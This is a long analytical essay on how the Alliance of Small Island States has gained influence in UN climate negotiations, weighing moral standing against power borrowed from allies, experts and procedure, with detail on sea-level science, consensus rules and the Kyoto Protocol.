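# Small island states as the moral voice of climate negotiations, and who could play that role for AI

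## The islands, their alliance and how UN climate talks decide

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) is a group of 39 small island and low-lying coastal countries that have negotiated together in United Nations climate talks since 1990. Its members have almost no economic or military power, but many observers credit them with getting the aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C into the 2015 Paris Agreement.

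### The members and the threat to them

AOSIS's *Member States* lists 16 countries in the Caribbean, 14 in the Pacific and nine in a region that runs from the Atlantic coast of Africa across the Indian Ocean to the South China Sea. Belize, Guyana, Suriname and Guinea-Bissau are members though they lie mostly on the mainland. Papua New Guinea has around ten million people, Niue has fewer than two thousand, and Singapore is among the richest countries in the world. By a rough count, the 39 members together have a little under 1% of the world's people and produce about 1% of its economic output, around half of it in Singapore.

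Their contribution to climate change is just as small. Small island developing states (SIDS), the UN category to which most AOSIS members belong, produce less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to Scobie's *Environmental justice for Small Island Developing States*. In the climate talks, though, each country counts as one party whatever its size. The treaty has 198 parties, meaning governments that have joined it, and about a fifth of them are AOSIS members.

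Sea level rises because water expands as it warms and because melting ice on land runs into the ocean. Long before a low island goes under, storm swells and very high tides that once stopped at the beach reach houses and fields, and carry away some of the shore as they retreat. Tuvalu lies only about 15 feet (4.6 metres) above the sea, according to the Stimson Center's *The 1 Percent for Climate*, so its people have no high ground to move to. When Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, returned to his country's Helen Island after 40 years, he found two-thirds of it gone, including burial grounds, according to the Associated Press report *'We're not giving up'* (Borenstein and Delgado, 2026). This is one leader's account of one island rather than a survey, but it shows how much a small island can lose within a lifetime.

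An atoll, a ring of coral islets around a lagoon, can run out of fresh water before the sea covers it. Rain soaks into the ground and floats in a thin layer on top of the heavier salt water. Waves that wash over an islet contaminate this layer with salt, and the rising sea thins it. The president of the Marshall Islands, Hilda Heine, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that salt water was poisoning her country's wells. An atoll without drinking water or crops is uninhabitable even if it is still above water, and Scobie warns that some atoll states could reach that point within decades.

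Heat also kills coral. Reefs break the force of waves, shelter the fish that islanders eat, and supply the sand and rubble from which atoll islets form, so a dying reef makes flooding and erosion worse. On the higher islands of the Caribbean, the main fear is a hurricane that wrecks much of the economy overnight and leaves debt for the next generation. Unlike Papua New Guinea, Kiribati or Tuvalu could lose the habitable territory on which a nation depends, which is what their leaders mean by an existential threat.

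### How the alliance began and how it works

In 1987, waves flooded much of Malé, the capital of the Maldives. President Maumoon Abdul Gayoom raised the matter that year at a Commonwealth summit and then at the UN General Assembly. E-International Relations' *Climate Ideas as Drivers of Pacific Islands' Regional Politics and Cooperation* identifies these speeches as the source of the claim that climate change could mean the "death of a nation", and of the accompanying argument that small islands are a special case.

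The Maldives then invited other small states to a conference on sea-level rise in Malé in November 1989. *Leading from the Frontline* (Morgan, Carter and Manoa, 2024) recounts how governments from the Pacific, the Caribbean, the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean called there for a climate treaty and set up an action group to coordinate their positions. They built on that group to found AOSIS a year later, at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva. Scientists supported them at the same meeting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific assessment body, warned in its first report that atoll nations lying almost entirely within three metres of sea level could lose much of their beaches and farmland. Tuvalu's prime minister, Bikenibeu Paeniu, told the conference that his people had "done the least to create" the danger. The islands have argued ever since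 that they face a grave threat they did very little to cause.

AOSIS has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025, *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight*). A bureau of three ambassadors to the UN, one from each region, leads it, and one of the three serves as chair (The Statesman's Yearbook, 2018, *Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)*). The United Nations' *Bureau of the AOSIS* lists Ilana Seid of Palau as the current chair, alongside ambassadors from Antigua and Barbuda and from Cabo Verde. Officials from member governments do the rest of the work, each covering a subject on behalf of all 39 members.

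In *Pacific voices fighting to keep 1.5°C alive*, Tikotikoivatu-Sefeti (2026) followed Charlene Hoff of the Cook Islands foreign ministry, who coordinated the islands' position on cutting emissions at the November 2026 conference. By six in the morning Hoff was reading messages about talks that might have run through the night. AOSIS delegates then met to agree on the day's priorities. Whenever new text appeared, they checked it for gaps and prepared a reply.

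Small delegations almost have to divide the work this way. According to the *Presiding Officers' Guide* of the UNFCCC (2025) secretariat, which runs the talks, the detailed bargaining happens in many parallel meetings, all held only in English. A government with only a handful of delegates cannot cover them all. Some of the most sensitive sessions are also invitation-only and do not appear on the public programme. The official in charge commonly asks each negotiating group to nominate someone, so a state too small to be invited itself can still have a colleague from its group in the room.

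The Conversation reported that the president of the 2023 Dubai conference declared the final agreement adopted while the small islands' representatives were not in the hall. This confused their lead negotiator, Anne Rasmussen of Samoa.

### How a climate conference decides

The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty whose parties meet each year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* lists 16 negotiating groups, including AOSIS, and countries may belong to several. Most of the islands are also in the Group of 77 and China, according to Climate Policy Info Hub. This main bloc of developing countries has about 135 members, including large emitters such as India and oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia. The islands share its demand that rich countries pay, but they often oppose its oil producers on how fast the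 world should give up fossil fuels, and then they speak for themselves. When they do, they speak later in full sessions, because the chair by custom calls first on four groups whose memberships do not overlap, including the Group of 77 and China.

Almost every decision at UN climate talks needs consensus, which in UN practice means general agreement without a vote or any formal objection. A country that dislikes a text can still let it pass and put its reservations on the record afterwards.

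The UN climate talks decide by consensus because countries never agreed on a voting rule. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) traces the practice to a dispute before the first COP in 1995. The draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, which is ordinary in UN bodies. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters, advised by lobbyists tied to fossil fuel interests, refused to accept this. Donor countries refused to let decisions about money go to a vote. Every COP has since applied the draft rules except the one on voting. The same rules reserve a seat for the islands on the bureau that helps run each conference.

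On paper, a single country can block any new decision. If it confirms that it is formally objecting, the president cannot declare consensus and has to suspend the meeting, postpone the item or persuade the country to drop its objection. Under Rule 16, unfinished items then carry over to the next session. Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* describes how a text on adapting to climate change moved this way from a 2026 meeting to that November's COP.

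In practice much depends on who presides. Depledge recalls that six countries kept the 2009 Copenhagen Accord from formal adoption. A year later in Cancún, the president overruled Bolivia on the ground that consensus does not mean unanimity. In Doha in 2012, the president ignored Russia's request to speak and pushed an amendment through. Yet in 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, and the text was dropped. Size alone does not explain which objections succeed, since Russia was overridden in 2012 but got its way in 2018.

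A country can block a text by objecting to it but cannot use an objection to get the text it wants, so the veto is more useful to some countries than to others. When a decision fails, the status quo continues, which suits a government that wants to keep selling oil but means more warming for an atoll state. A rich country that is dissatisfied with the outcome can still build sea walls. The Tribune's *Why consensus does not always serve small countries* (2026) grants that consensus gives small states a voice they would otherwise lack, but adds that countries with unequal capacity to withstand delay negotiate from unequal positions.

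The rules also depend on the type of text being negotiated. Treaty text, such as the Paris Agreement, binds the governments that ratify it and is hard to change. If consensus fails, an amendment can pass by a three-quarters vote, so just over a quarter of the votes is enough to defeat it. Governments must then ratify any amendment that passes, one by one. Only parties to the Paris Agreement may vote on amending it, and the islands make up about a fifth of them. If every party voted, the islands would need only around ten allies to block a change to the 1.5°C aim. A COP decision takes effect without ratification once the closing session adopts it, and its force is usually more political than legal. A cover decision is the overarching political text that the country presiding over a COP tries to get adopted at the end, containing the messages it wants the world to notice. A COP doesn't have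 to produce one, and the 2026 conference in Antalya (COP31) failed to agree on one, as Sanders (2026) noted in *World's vulnerable nations must unite to make their numbers count*.

### What a temperature goal is

In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. These limits refer to the average temperature of the whole planet over many years, so one hot year does not breach them. They don't give any country a quota, because each government writes its own pledge. Scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before it exceeds a given limit, compare that with the sum of the pledges and publish the gap. Lowering the limit by half a degree shrinks the remaining amount and brings forward the date by which countries have to stop burning fossil fuels, which is why oil exporters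 also care about the limit.

The half degree matters to low islands because their ground is only a few metres high, their layer of fresh water is shallow, and many of their corals already live close to the hottest water they can stand. Ice sheets respond slowly, so the sea keeps rising long after temperatures level off. Rasmussen told Borenstein and Delgado that each fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible sea-level rise. Adelle Thomas, a Bahamian climate expert whom Delgado and Fraser (2026) interviewed in Antalya for *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'*, called 1.5°C "a survival threshold". The physical threshold is less sharp, since the islands are already losing land and wells and the damage does not suddenly jump at 1.5°C. But negotiators need a number, and a lower one means less damage.

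Scientists and the UN now expect long-term average warming to pass the 1.5°C limit within a year or two. The remaining hope is for a temporary overshoot, with temperatures falling back below the limit later this century.

### The puzzle

Seid, who chairs AOSIS, the islands' alliance, told Delgado and Fraser that individually the islands have "little leverage". Yet Wilkinson and Gmeiner credit AOSIS with shaping some of the most important climate agreements of recent decades, and Borenstein and Delgado write that island nations got the Paris goal tightened. Sanders, writing about Antalya, describes vulnerable countries that cannot win commitments to match the danger they face. A good explanation has to cover both why the islands have influenced what agreements say and why they have not won enough action. It would also help anyone who hopes for a similar voice in negotiations on advanced AI,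 because each of the three main explanations suggests something different to copy.

The first is moral standing. Others find the islands' demands hard to refuse because climate change threatens to destroy the islands, which barely caused it. The second is what the political scientist Carola Betzold calls borrowed power, the influence a weak party draws from allies, experts and principles that others already accept. The third is that strong states chose to make the concessions because doing so required little of them or served their own ends.

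## The case that moral standing is itself a source of power

On the first explanation, governments that wanted nothing from the islands gave way to them because the islands were in the right and everyone could see it. AOSIS (2026) described its island members in these terms in a June 2026 statement to UN negotiations on sea-level rise, calling them "the conscience of the climate process".

### The argument and its premises

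The islands argue that climate change may end a whole nation that did almost nothing to cause it, and that other countries can afford to prevent this. If so, those countries owe it to that nation to act. According to E-International Relations, the governments that met in Malé in 1989 drew this conclusion when they declared that the world's nations had "a moral obligation" to stabilise and then reduce greenhouse gases.

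Losing a nation is worse than losing the same number of homes somewhere else. People who leave a flooded city can usually settle in another part of their own country and keep its laws, language and passport. Tuvaluans could not do that if all of Tuvalu became uninhabitable. Caleb Christopher, a legal adviser to the Marshall Islands' mission to the UN, told the UN's magazine, UN Chronicle (2009), that the UN Charter makes little distinction between an invading army and a rising sea that wipes out an island. The comparison is well chosen because every government relies on the rule that nobody may abolish a member state by force.

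Because the islands did little to cause climate change, their requests for help are also claims of justice. Ronny Jumeau, then the Seychelles' ambassador to the UN, asked the magazine's readers to imagine a neighbour who floods his house, lends him the money to clean it up and charges him interest for the rest of his life. Some rich countries accept that they are to blame. Carsten Staur, Denmark's ambassador, said in the same article that industrialised countries had of course created the problem.

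Staur then challenged the weakest premise, which was about prevention. He said that even if the mostly rich countries of the OECD stopped emitting, the world would still warm by more than 2°C, so large developing countries had to act as well. No single country can save Tuvalu, and each can say that its own cuts would make no difference. Cutting emissions is also much harder for some countries than for others. Denmark can give up coal more easily than India can, and Saudi Arabia would lose its main export.

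In a 2009 speech published by the Maldives President's Office, then-president Mohamed Nasheed argued that countries want electricity and transport rather than coal and oil, and that low-carbon alternatives could already supply both. He asked large developing countries to cut their emissions to 30% below business as usual by 2020, and offered his own country's pledge to become carbon-neutral as an example. His claim about alternatives was hard to defend in 2009. It is much easier to defend now that solar and wind power are cheap, though it still offers little to a government that depends on oil revenue. His argument makes a good case that the big emitters together owe the islands action, but it is less clear about how much any particular country owes.

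### How a moral claim could move a government

A people can have a just claim and still have no influence. Moral standing is a source of power only if a government with nothing to gain from granting the claim would lose something by refusing it.

On the last day of the 2007 climate conference in Bali, the American delegate declined to support the plan for new negotiations. Kevin Conrad of Papua New Guinea told the United States to lead or get out of the way. The hall applauded, and within minutes the United States reversed its position, according to UN Chronicle. This is good evidence that public embarrassment can work in climate talks, but weaker evidence that a threatened nation has special authority, because Papua New Guinea is in no danger of disappearing and Conrad's remark was about American leadership rather than anyone's survival.

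A government also harms itself when it breaks with principles it has publicly endorsed. Political scientists call the tactic of exploiting this "rhetorical action". The preamble to the UNFCCC, which every party has accepted, recalls that states are responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. When an island quotes this to a large emitter, the emitter can act, argue that the case is an exception, or disown a principle that it may later want to use against a polluting neighbour.

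Corbett, Xu and Weller (2019), in *Norm entrepreneurship and diffusion 'from below' in international organisations*, traced how small states used this tactic well beyond the climate talks. They drew on more than 80 interviews with ambassadors and international civil servants in Geneva, New York and some of the small states. The islands started from two undisputed ideas, the equality of sovereign states and the right to development, and argued that it was unfair to class Tuvalu as a "developing country" alongside China or Brazil. Despite resistance from larger states, they won their own working groups, seats on the boards of climate funds, subsidies for attending meetings, and World Bank and IMF lending better suited to very small economies.

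Corbett and colleagues call the skill behind this the "competent performance of vulnerability". Besides making moral arguments, the small states banded together so they could threaten to block decisions, and they turned up regularly to do each organisation's routine work. But when Corbett and colleagues wrote, the islands had not won compensation for climate damage, which was what they most wanted from the vulnerability claim.

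Finally, moral standing can make a position hard to reject in public. A negotiator who prefers a 2°C limit would rather talk about cost and realism. The islands' slogan, "1.5 to stay alive", tied the number to survival, so a delegate who rejected 1.5°C seemed to be telling a country to disappear. The consensus rule adds to the pressure because a government that wants to stop a text may have to object in front of everyone. Graciela Chichilnisky, a Columbia University professor who helped draft the Kyoto Protocol, told UN Chronicle that the Group of 77 would find it difficult to reject any agreement that the islands had accepted.

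All of these pressures affect what a government says in public. A government can escape them by agreeing to the islands' wording and then burning as much coal as before. They are also weaker in closed meetings, and against governments that care little what foreigners or their own voters think. If moral standing is a source of power, its effects should therefore show up more in the texts of agreements than in emissions.

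### The islands before Copenhagen

*Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations* (Águeda Corneloup and Mol, 2014) is the best-known study of this kind of power. It covers the months before the December 2009 summit in Copenhagen and compares what the islands got with their three demands: a 1.5°C limit, money for adapting to climate change, and a legally binding agreement.

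They sorted the ways a country can lead a negotiation into five types. The table gives their scheme as two later works explain it, Gurresø's *Understanding the Power Resources of Small Island States* (2022) and Baues and Wiese's *Alliance of Small Island States* (2025).

| Type of leadership | Where the influence comes from | The islands' position in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Wealth, resources and political weight | Almost none |
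| Entrepreneurial | Bargaining skill, agenda-setting and campaigning | Strong: the "1.5 to stay alive" campaign, and persistence with the draft text |
| Intellectual | New concepts, scientific arguments and scientists' support | Strong: they used research to argue that 2°C was too much |
| Environmental | Ambitious policies at home | Mixed: the Maldives pledged carbon neutrality, but few islands had sent the UN plans for their own emissions |
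| Moral | A story of little blame, great vulnerability and urgency | Strong: it ran through everything else they did |

Águeda Corneloup and Mol concluded that the islands made particular use of moral claims and secured a "surprisingly large part" of their agenda in the final Copenhagen Accord. The islands held out for 1.5°C to the end, and the figure stayed in the negotiating text beside 2°C until the formal talks stalled. A smaller group of leaders then drafted the Accord, which referred to 2°C and promised only to consider 1.5°C in a later review. It also promised money for adaptation and named small islands among those who should get it first. The islands did not get the legally binding agreement they had demanded. Winning something on two of their three demands was a surprisingly good result only in comparison with how little structural power they had.

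The two researchers attribute the islands' success especially to what they call discourse coalitions, loose groupings of governments and other organisations that share an account of a problem and repeat it. On this reading, much of the moral story's effect was indirect, because it gave campaigners, scientists and other vulnerable countries something simple to say, and they applied the pressure. That fits the view that moral standing is a source of power, but it fits the borrowed-power explanation just as well. A study of one summit also cannot show what the islands would have won with the same allies and science but a less moving story.

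Later work in the same tradition gives moral claims a smaller role. Gurresø watched the 2019 conference in Madrid, where the islands wanted more help with loss and damage, meaning climate harm that countries can no longer prevent or adapt to. The islands reminded rich countries of their historical responsibility and described particular losses. But when the talks stalled, the islands tried to restart them with compromise wording that included some of what rich countries wanted. Nobody had estimated how much money was needed, and rich countries could deflect the islands' demands by pointing to what they already paid into other funds. Countries seem able to avoid answering a moral claim to money until it comes with a figure. Neither that conference nor the next one created the finance facility that developing countries had asked for.

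Floriánová (2019), in the master's thesis *Against all odds*, found that vulnerability had become a "moral asset" for the islands, but that they combined it with other strategies and that each hardly worked alone. The thesis draws on documents and only two interviews, both with people who negotiated for the islands, including Tuvalu's long-serving envoy Ian Fry. Floriánová adds that the islands' power on climate change does not carry over to other subjects. Corbett and colleagues' findings suggest it carries over a little, since small states made similar claims at the World Trade Organization, though they based those claims on the fragility of small economies. Genovese (2020), in *Weak States at Global Climate Negotiations*, offers a rival theory that strong states provide weak states with their moral authority.

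### The argument the alliance did not use

Wallbott (2014), in *Keeping discourses separate*, used frame analysis to examine how close to 50 AOSIS submissions and statements defined the problem and what remedy they recommended. She expected the alliance to link climate change to human rights, the most developed moral language in international law, because she reasoned that the link would strengthen the islands' moral and legal case. She found no such link. The alliance wrote instead about science, its members' own example, climate change as a common concern and established principles of international cooperation.

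Wallbott offers three possible reasons. The first is that a duty to respect someone's rights is clearest when one party's conduct can be traced to another's suffering, and nobody can show that a particular country's emissions flooded a particular village. The second is that AOSIS speaks for 39 governments with different political systems and different records on rights at home, and some of them would have reason to keep the subject out of a common text. The third is that the negotiators work in climate diplomacy and use its vocabulary. There is also a tactical reason, which is that negotiators can compromise more easily over money or dates than over moral values.

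Individual islands were willing to make human rights arguments in other settings. In March 2008, after intense lobbying by the Maldives, the UN Human Rights Council passed a resolution calling climate change an immediate and far-reaching threat to people around the world, according to UN Chronicle. The alliance kept such arguments out of the climate talks. It still used little rights language in the eight-episode podcast it produced before the 2021 Glasgow conference. Baues and Wiese counted 55 uses of "action" in the podcast but only 15 of "human rights" and "civil rights" combined.

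The alliance still made moral arguments. *Small Islands Developing States* (Shams Hakimi, 2021), another master's thesis, found a moral foundation under the whole case that AOSIS made between 2007 and 2017. The two findings are compatible. The islands argued about what states owe one another: who caused the damage, who should act first and who should pay. Governments had already written much of that into the 1992 treaty, so the islands seem to have been holding them to principles they had signed more than appealing to conscience in general.

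### Are the atolls disappearing?

The moral argument depends on the fact that some nations could cease to exist, but the evidence for this is more complicated than the usual picture of sinking islands.

*Patterns of island change and persistence offer alternate adaptation pathways* (Kench, Ford and Owen, 2018) measured the shorelines of all 101 islands of Tuvalu in images from 1971 to 2014. The sea there rose by about 15 centimetres, twice as fast as the global average, but Tuvalu's land area grew by 2.9%. Of the islands, 73 grew and 28 shrank, and the only one that vanished had covered less than a tenth of a hectare. People had built very little along the shores, so land reclamation does not explain the growth. In Virginie Duvat's 2019 survey of 709 islands on 30 atolls in the Pacific and Indian Oceans, nearly nine in ten had also kept their size or grown.

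Waves explain most of this. As the sea rises, stronger waves cross the reef, pick up the sand and broken coral that the reef keeps producing, and drop them on the islets' shores. In 1972 Cyclone Bebe dumped so much rubble on the reef at Funafuti, Tuvalu's main atoll, that smaller waves were still adding it to the islands four decades later. A 2020 modelling study, *Coral reef islands can accrete vertically in response to sea level rise*, shows that waves washing over an islet can also carry sediment from its front to its top and back side, raising the islet and shifting it across the reef.

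Such a wave is a disaster for anyone who lives there, because it floods houses and roads and leaves salt in the groundwater. In an aerial photograph, the new bank of gravel looks like a gain in land, but nobody can farm it or get drinking water from it. Land area is a poor measure of whether people can stay, since the process that lets an islet survive can also drive its inhabitants out.

Storlazzi and colleagues (2018), in *Most atolls will be uninhabitable by the mid-21st century*, studied flooding and water rather than land area. They found that once waves wash over an island every year, buildings and roads are damaged too often and the groundwater has no time to recover between floods. The title goes further than their evidence. *Coastal flooding and mean sea-level rise allowances in atoll island* (2022) points out that they worked from a single island, Roi-Namur in the Marshall Islands.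 Atolls differ in reef width and in the waves that reach them, and people can build defences or raise the ground.

Newer work supports the concern about flooding but makes the date much less certain. In July 2022, a swell from a distant storm coincided with a very high tide and flooded 20 islands in the Maldives. *Numerical modelling of the 1 July 2022 flooding event, Southwest Huvadhoo Atoll* (2025) estimates that such a flood occurs about once in 25 years but could occur every few years by 2050 as seas rise. *Predicting wave overtopping thresholds on coral reef-island shorelines with future sea-level rise* (2018) found that the lowest islands it examined would flood chronically after a rise of 10 to 40 centimetres, while others might stay habitable beyond 2100. A 2022 review, *Nature-based solutions for atoll habitability*, gives a range of 26 to 114 centimetres, depending on emissions,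 for sea-level rise by 2100 in the central Pacific, where islands rarely stand more than two metres above the sea.

Both sides of this debate rely on assumptions that may fail. According to *Reef islands have continually adjusted to environmental change* (2023), the flood models hold an island's size and height fixed, although real islands change shape. The hopeful studies assume that reefs will stay healthy enough to supply sand and rubble, as they did in the past. Duvat's *Rapid human-driven undermining of atoll island capacity to adjust* (2019) warns that this supply can fail where coral dies or people interfere with the shore, and that the islands then shrink and may eventually disappear. Kench and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether Tuvalu's islands could keep their size if high emissions doubled the rate of sea-level rise.

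They do think the "rhetoric of loss" has done harm, because it has kept governments from planning for islands that will still be there. Half of Tuvalu's people live on Fogafale, which has more than 3,400 people per square kilometre. Vaitupu, which is three times as large and more stable, has about 300 per square kilometre. Moving people within the country would be hard on a society with old ties to particular land, but they would still live in Tuvalu.

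The premise holds if it is stated more carefully. In Tuvalu, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives, there is a serious risk that most of the country will become uninhabitable. How soon depends on emissions, the reefs and money for adaptation. That risk is enough to establish a duty, so the moral conclusion still holds. However, the claim does not apply to all 39 members, and even the most exposed face dangers besides climate change. *Sustaining Development in Small Islands* (Bishop, Bouhia and colleagues, 2024) lists the backlash against globalisation and great-power rivalry as two other threats to the viability of small island states.

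The islands are also trying to keep their legal existence even if they lose their land. In its June 2026 statement, AOSIS asked for the UN declaration on sea-level rise to cover the continuity of statehood and of UN membership. If other governments agree, a state could legally continue to exist after its territory became uninhabitable. Its people would then stand to lose their home but not their statehood or UN seat, and their moral claim would have to rest on the loss of their home.

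### Victims or fighters

Some critics accept that climate change endangers the islands but object to how outsiders tell their story. In her 2010 article *Wishful sinking*, the geographer Carol Farbotko argued that outsiders had turned Tuvalu into a laboratory for their own fears about the climate. Journalists and environmentalists wanted proof that warming was real, and a drowned country would be ideal. In such a story, the islands are most useful once they are gone, and the people who live there serve as evidence of warming.

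Lee and Smith (2010) make a related point about trade and development in *Small state discourses in the international political economy*. They argue that calling small states inherently vulnerable treats their size as the problem and draws attention away from the unequal power of other countries, which people could change. The islands avoid some of this in their climate argument by saying who is responsible, though a photograph of a flooded house does not show who emitted the carbon dioxide.

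Many islanders dislike the story too. The Pacific Climate Warriors, a network of young campaigners, use the slogan "We are not drowning, we are fighting". Theys (2021), in *Leading the Way*, writes of "a connected sea of islands fighting against climate change". Carter and Howard (2020) studied Pacific women in the negotiations, especially at the 2015 Paris conference. They found the women taking on leadership roles, and offer their findings to counter the image of passive victims. *When reframing becomes reclassification*, in The Round Table, describes how a growing number of governments now present their countries as Large Ocean States because they have rights over vast areas of sea.

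The change of image may cost these states money. Corbett and colleagues explain that trade concessions, cheap loans and aid go to countries that can show they are poor and vulnerable, so a state that successfully presents itself as large and capable may lose them. In 2009, the Maldives was facing the loss of its status as one of the poorest countries, and its ambassador complained that the promotion did nothing to reduce its exposure to the sea. But stressing weakness also costs money. Jumeau told UN Chronicle that the more noise the islands made about their plight, the more they frightened off investors and tourists.

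The fighters' version seems better for gaining influence in negotiations. Every pressure on a reluctant government needs somebody to apply it, by quoting the treaty, objecting in the hall, or asking an awkward question on camera. Vulnerability gives islanders a reason to speak and others a reason to listen, but people who appear only as victims leave it to others to decide what should be done for them.

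### Consistency toward other peoples

The last objection is to the speakers rather than the argument. Samoa's Pa'olelei Luteru, then chair of AOSIS, claimed that small islands are the "moral voice of climate action." In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Whose Right to Exist?*, Shannon Brincat contrasts this claim with some Pacific members' UN votes on other peoples' right to govern themselves.

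In September 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution, with 124 votes in favour, calling on Israel to end its occupation of Palestinian territory within a year. Fiji, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Tonga and Tuvalu voted against it, and Kiribati, Samoa and Vanuatu abstained. Two months later 170 countries backed a milder text affirming the Palestinians' right to self-determination, and Micronesia and Nauru were among the six that opposed it. No Pacific island voted against similar resolutions in the mid-1990s. Brincat finds the same drift on Western Sahara, where several Pacific governments have withdrawn their recognition of the independence movement's state. On West Papua, which Indonesia governs, seven Pacific countries made a joint statement for self-determination in 2017, but six years later a group of Melanesian governments ruled that the main independence movement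 did not meet its criteria. Brincat judges that only Timor-Leste has stayed consistent.

Brincat argues that these governments are damaging themselves, because their climate case depends on a universal right of peoples to exist and govern themselves, and they weaken that right each time they deny it to somebody else. But Wallbott found that AOSIS had not linked its climate case to human rights at all, which counts against part of his argument because self-determination is a core provision of the two main human rights treaties. A demand that polluters stop damaging other countries does not depend on anyone's view of Palestine. The islands also did not cast these votes as a bloc. Micronesia and Palau, two of the most frequent opponents, depend on the United States for their defence and for much of their budget.

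The charge hurts the islands' standing more than their argument. Tuvalu's people are in the same danger however their ambassador voted, but a government that presents itself as the world's conscience can expect others to check its record. Brincat names no country that has refused a climate demand because of these votes. The votes are more likely to weaken support among the developing countries and campaigners who repeat the islands' story, many of whom also care about Palestinian statehood.

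## The case that the islands borrowed power from allies, experts and procedure

Betzold (2010), in *'Borrowing' Power to Influence International Negotiations*, argued that the islands gained their influence by borrowing power from others. She studied the years from 1990, when the islands founded AOSIS, to 1997, when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding emission targets. She concluded that AOSIS shaped the talks much more than one would expect from its members' own power.

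### Four ways to borrow

Negotiation theorists have long noticed that the side with more money and weapons does not always get its way. Betzold took the idea of borrowed power from two of them, William Zartman and Jeffrey Rubin, and applied it to the islands. Floriánová later used the same framework and describes its four kinds of strategy.

Process-based strategies use the way a negotiation runs. Small states form a coalition to cover every meeting between them, or they table a text early so that everyone else has to respond. Context-based strategies appeal to norms that other governments already accept, for example that the most vulnerable countries deserve special treatment. In target-based strategies, the weak side tries to convince the strong side that they want the same thing, as when the islands stressed that climate change would harm every country. Third-party strategies bring in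 help from outside the negotiation, such as from NGOs with expert staff or from journalists who can pressure a government at home.

The context-based strategies include most of what the first explanation calls moral standing. In Betzold's framework, even a moral claim is borrowed power, because it works only if others already accept the norm behind it. Morality matters in both explanations, but it is the main source of the islands' influence only in the first. In Betzold's, the moral claim was one tool among several and would have achieved little without a coalition, good lawyers and favourable rules.

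Small islands can borrow power more easily at the UN than in most other places. Larson (2005), in *Low Power Pacific Contributions to Multilateral Diplomacy*, notes that only governments may formally negotiate there, but companies, campaigners, foundations and regional alliances strongly influence them. She also finds UN talks more open than talks between two governments. An island that bargains alone with the United States over aid has few others to turn to for support.

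### What the islands asked for and what they got

AOSIS first wanted the 1992 Convention to recognise small islands as a special case, and it succeeded. The preamble counts low-lying and small island countries among the particularly vulnerable. Article 4 puts small islands at the top of a long list of countries whose needs governments must consider when they decide on funding, insurance and technology. *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012) recalls that three people who had negotiated for AOSIS later called the Convention "a singular triumph" for the alliance. But recognition required little of other governments, and they gave it to many countries. The list in Article 4 ends with countries that depend on fossil fuels and those that depend on transit through their neighbours, so the same clause covers Tuvalu's losses from the rising sea and Saudi Arabia's losses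 from climate policy.

The reserved seat on the COP bureau was a more unusual gain, because until then only the UN's five regional groups had held such seats. Under the climate talks' draft rules, each region gets two of the 11 places and small islands get the last one. A bureau member learns early how the president plans to run a conference and can raise objections in private. The islands then won places on the boards of the Green Climate Fund, the Adaptation Fund and the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under which rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones. The islands had to fight hard for these seats, but afterward they no longer needed an ally to get them into the meetings.

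They did much worse when they asked for money. In December 1991, while governments were still drafting the Convention, Vanuatu submitted AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991). It proposed an international climate fund to pay for measures against the effects of climate change, and a separate insurance pool for damage from sea-level rise. Developed countries would have to pay into the pool with new money rather than relabelled aid. Half of each country's share would depend on the size of its economy and half on its carbon dioxide emissions, a formula adapted from a treaty on nuclear accidents.

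The AOSIS plan was insurance only in a loose sense. Ordinary insurance works because many people pay a little to cover a loss that few of them will suffer. The sea is rising around every atoll, so no private insurer could cover the loss of land at a price an atoll state could afford. Under the plan, polluters would pay the premiums and the islands would make the claims, which comes close to compensation. Floriánová adds that the plan's supporters hoped a price on the damage would push governments to cut emissions.

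The plan stayed in the draft until the last negotiating session in May 1992, according to United Nations University's *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*. Governments then dropped it, leaving only general wording about vulnerable countries and insurance in Articles 3 and 4. The idea came up again at later meetings, but developing countries did not get a body devoted to loss and damage until 2013.

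The islands' most ambitious demand was for deep cuts in emissions. The Convention asked industrial countries only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In September 1994, Trinidad and Tobago submitted a draft protocol for AOSIS that would have required those countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. The Convention lets a COP adopt a protocol only if governments have had the text for at least six months, and the first COP was due to open in Berlin in late March 1995. AOSIS met the deadline, so ministers had a full legal draft to consider when they arrived.

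Governments agreed to negotiate new commitments for industrial countries. They did not adopt the AOSIS draft, but their decision listed it among the proposals to consider. Allies were important to this agreement. India led about 70 developing countries, without the oil exporters, in supporting such talks as long as developing countries took on no new commitments. Two years later, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol.

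| | AOSIS draft, 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut for industrial countries | At least 20% for each | At least 5% for the group, with a separate target for each country |
| Compared with | 1990 | 1990 for most countries |
| Deadline | 2005 | Average of 2008 to 2012 |
| Gases | Carbon dioxide, with targets for other gases to follow | Six gases counted together |
| New targets for developing countries | None | None |

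Governments kept the design that AOSIS had proposed, with binding cuts and deadlines for industrial countries only. But the cut they agreed to was 5%, a quarter of what AOSIS had proposed, and it came several years later. Even that was easier to meet than it looks, because emissions in Russia and Ukraine had already collapsed along with their economies, and countries could buy credits abroad instead of cutting at home. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the treaty.

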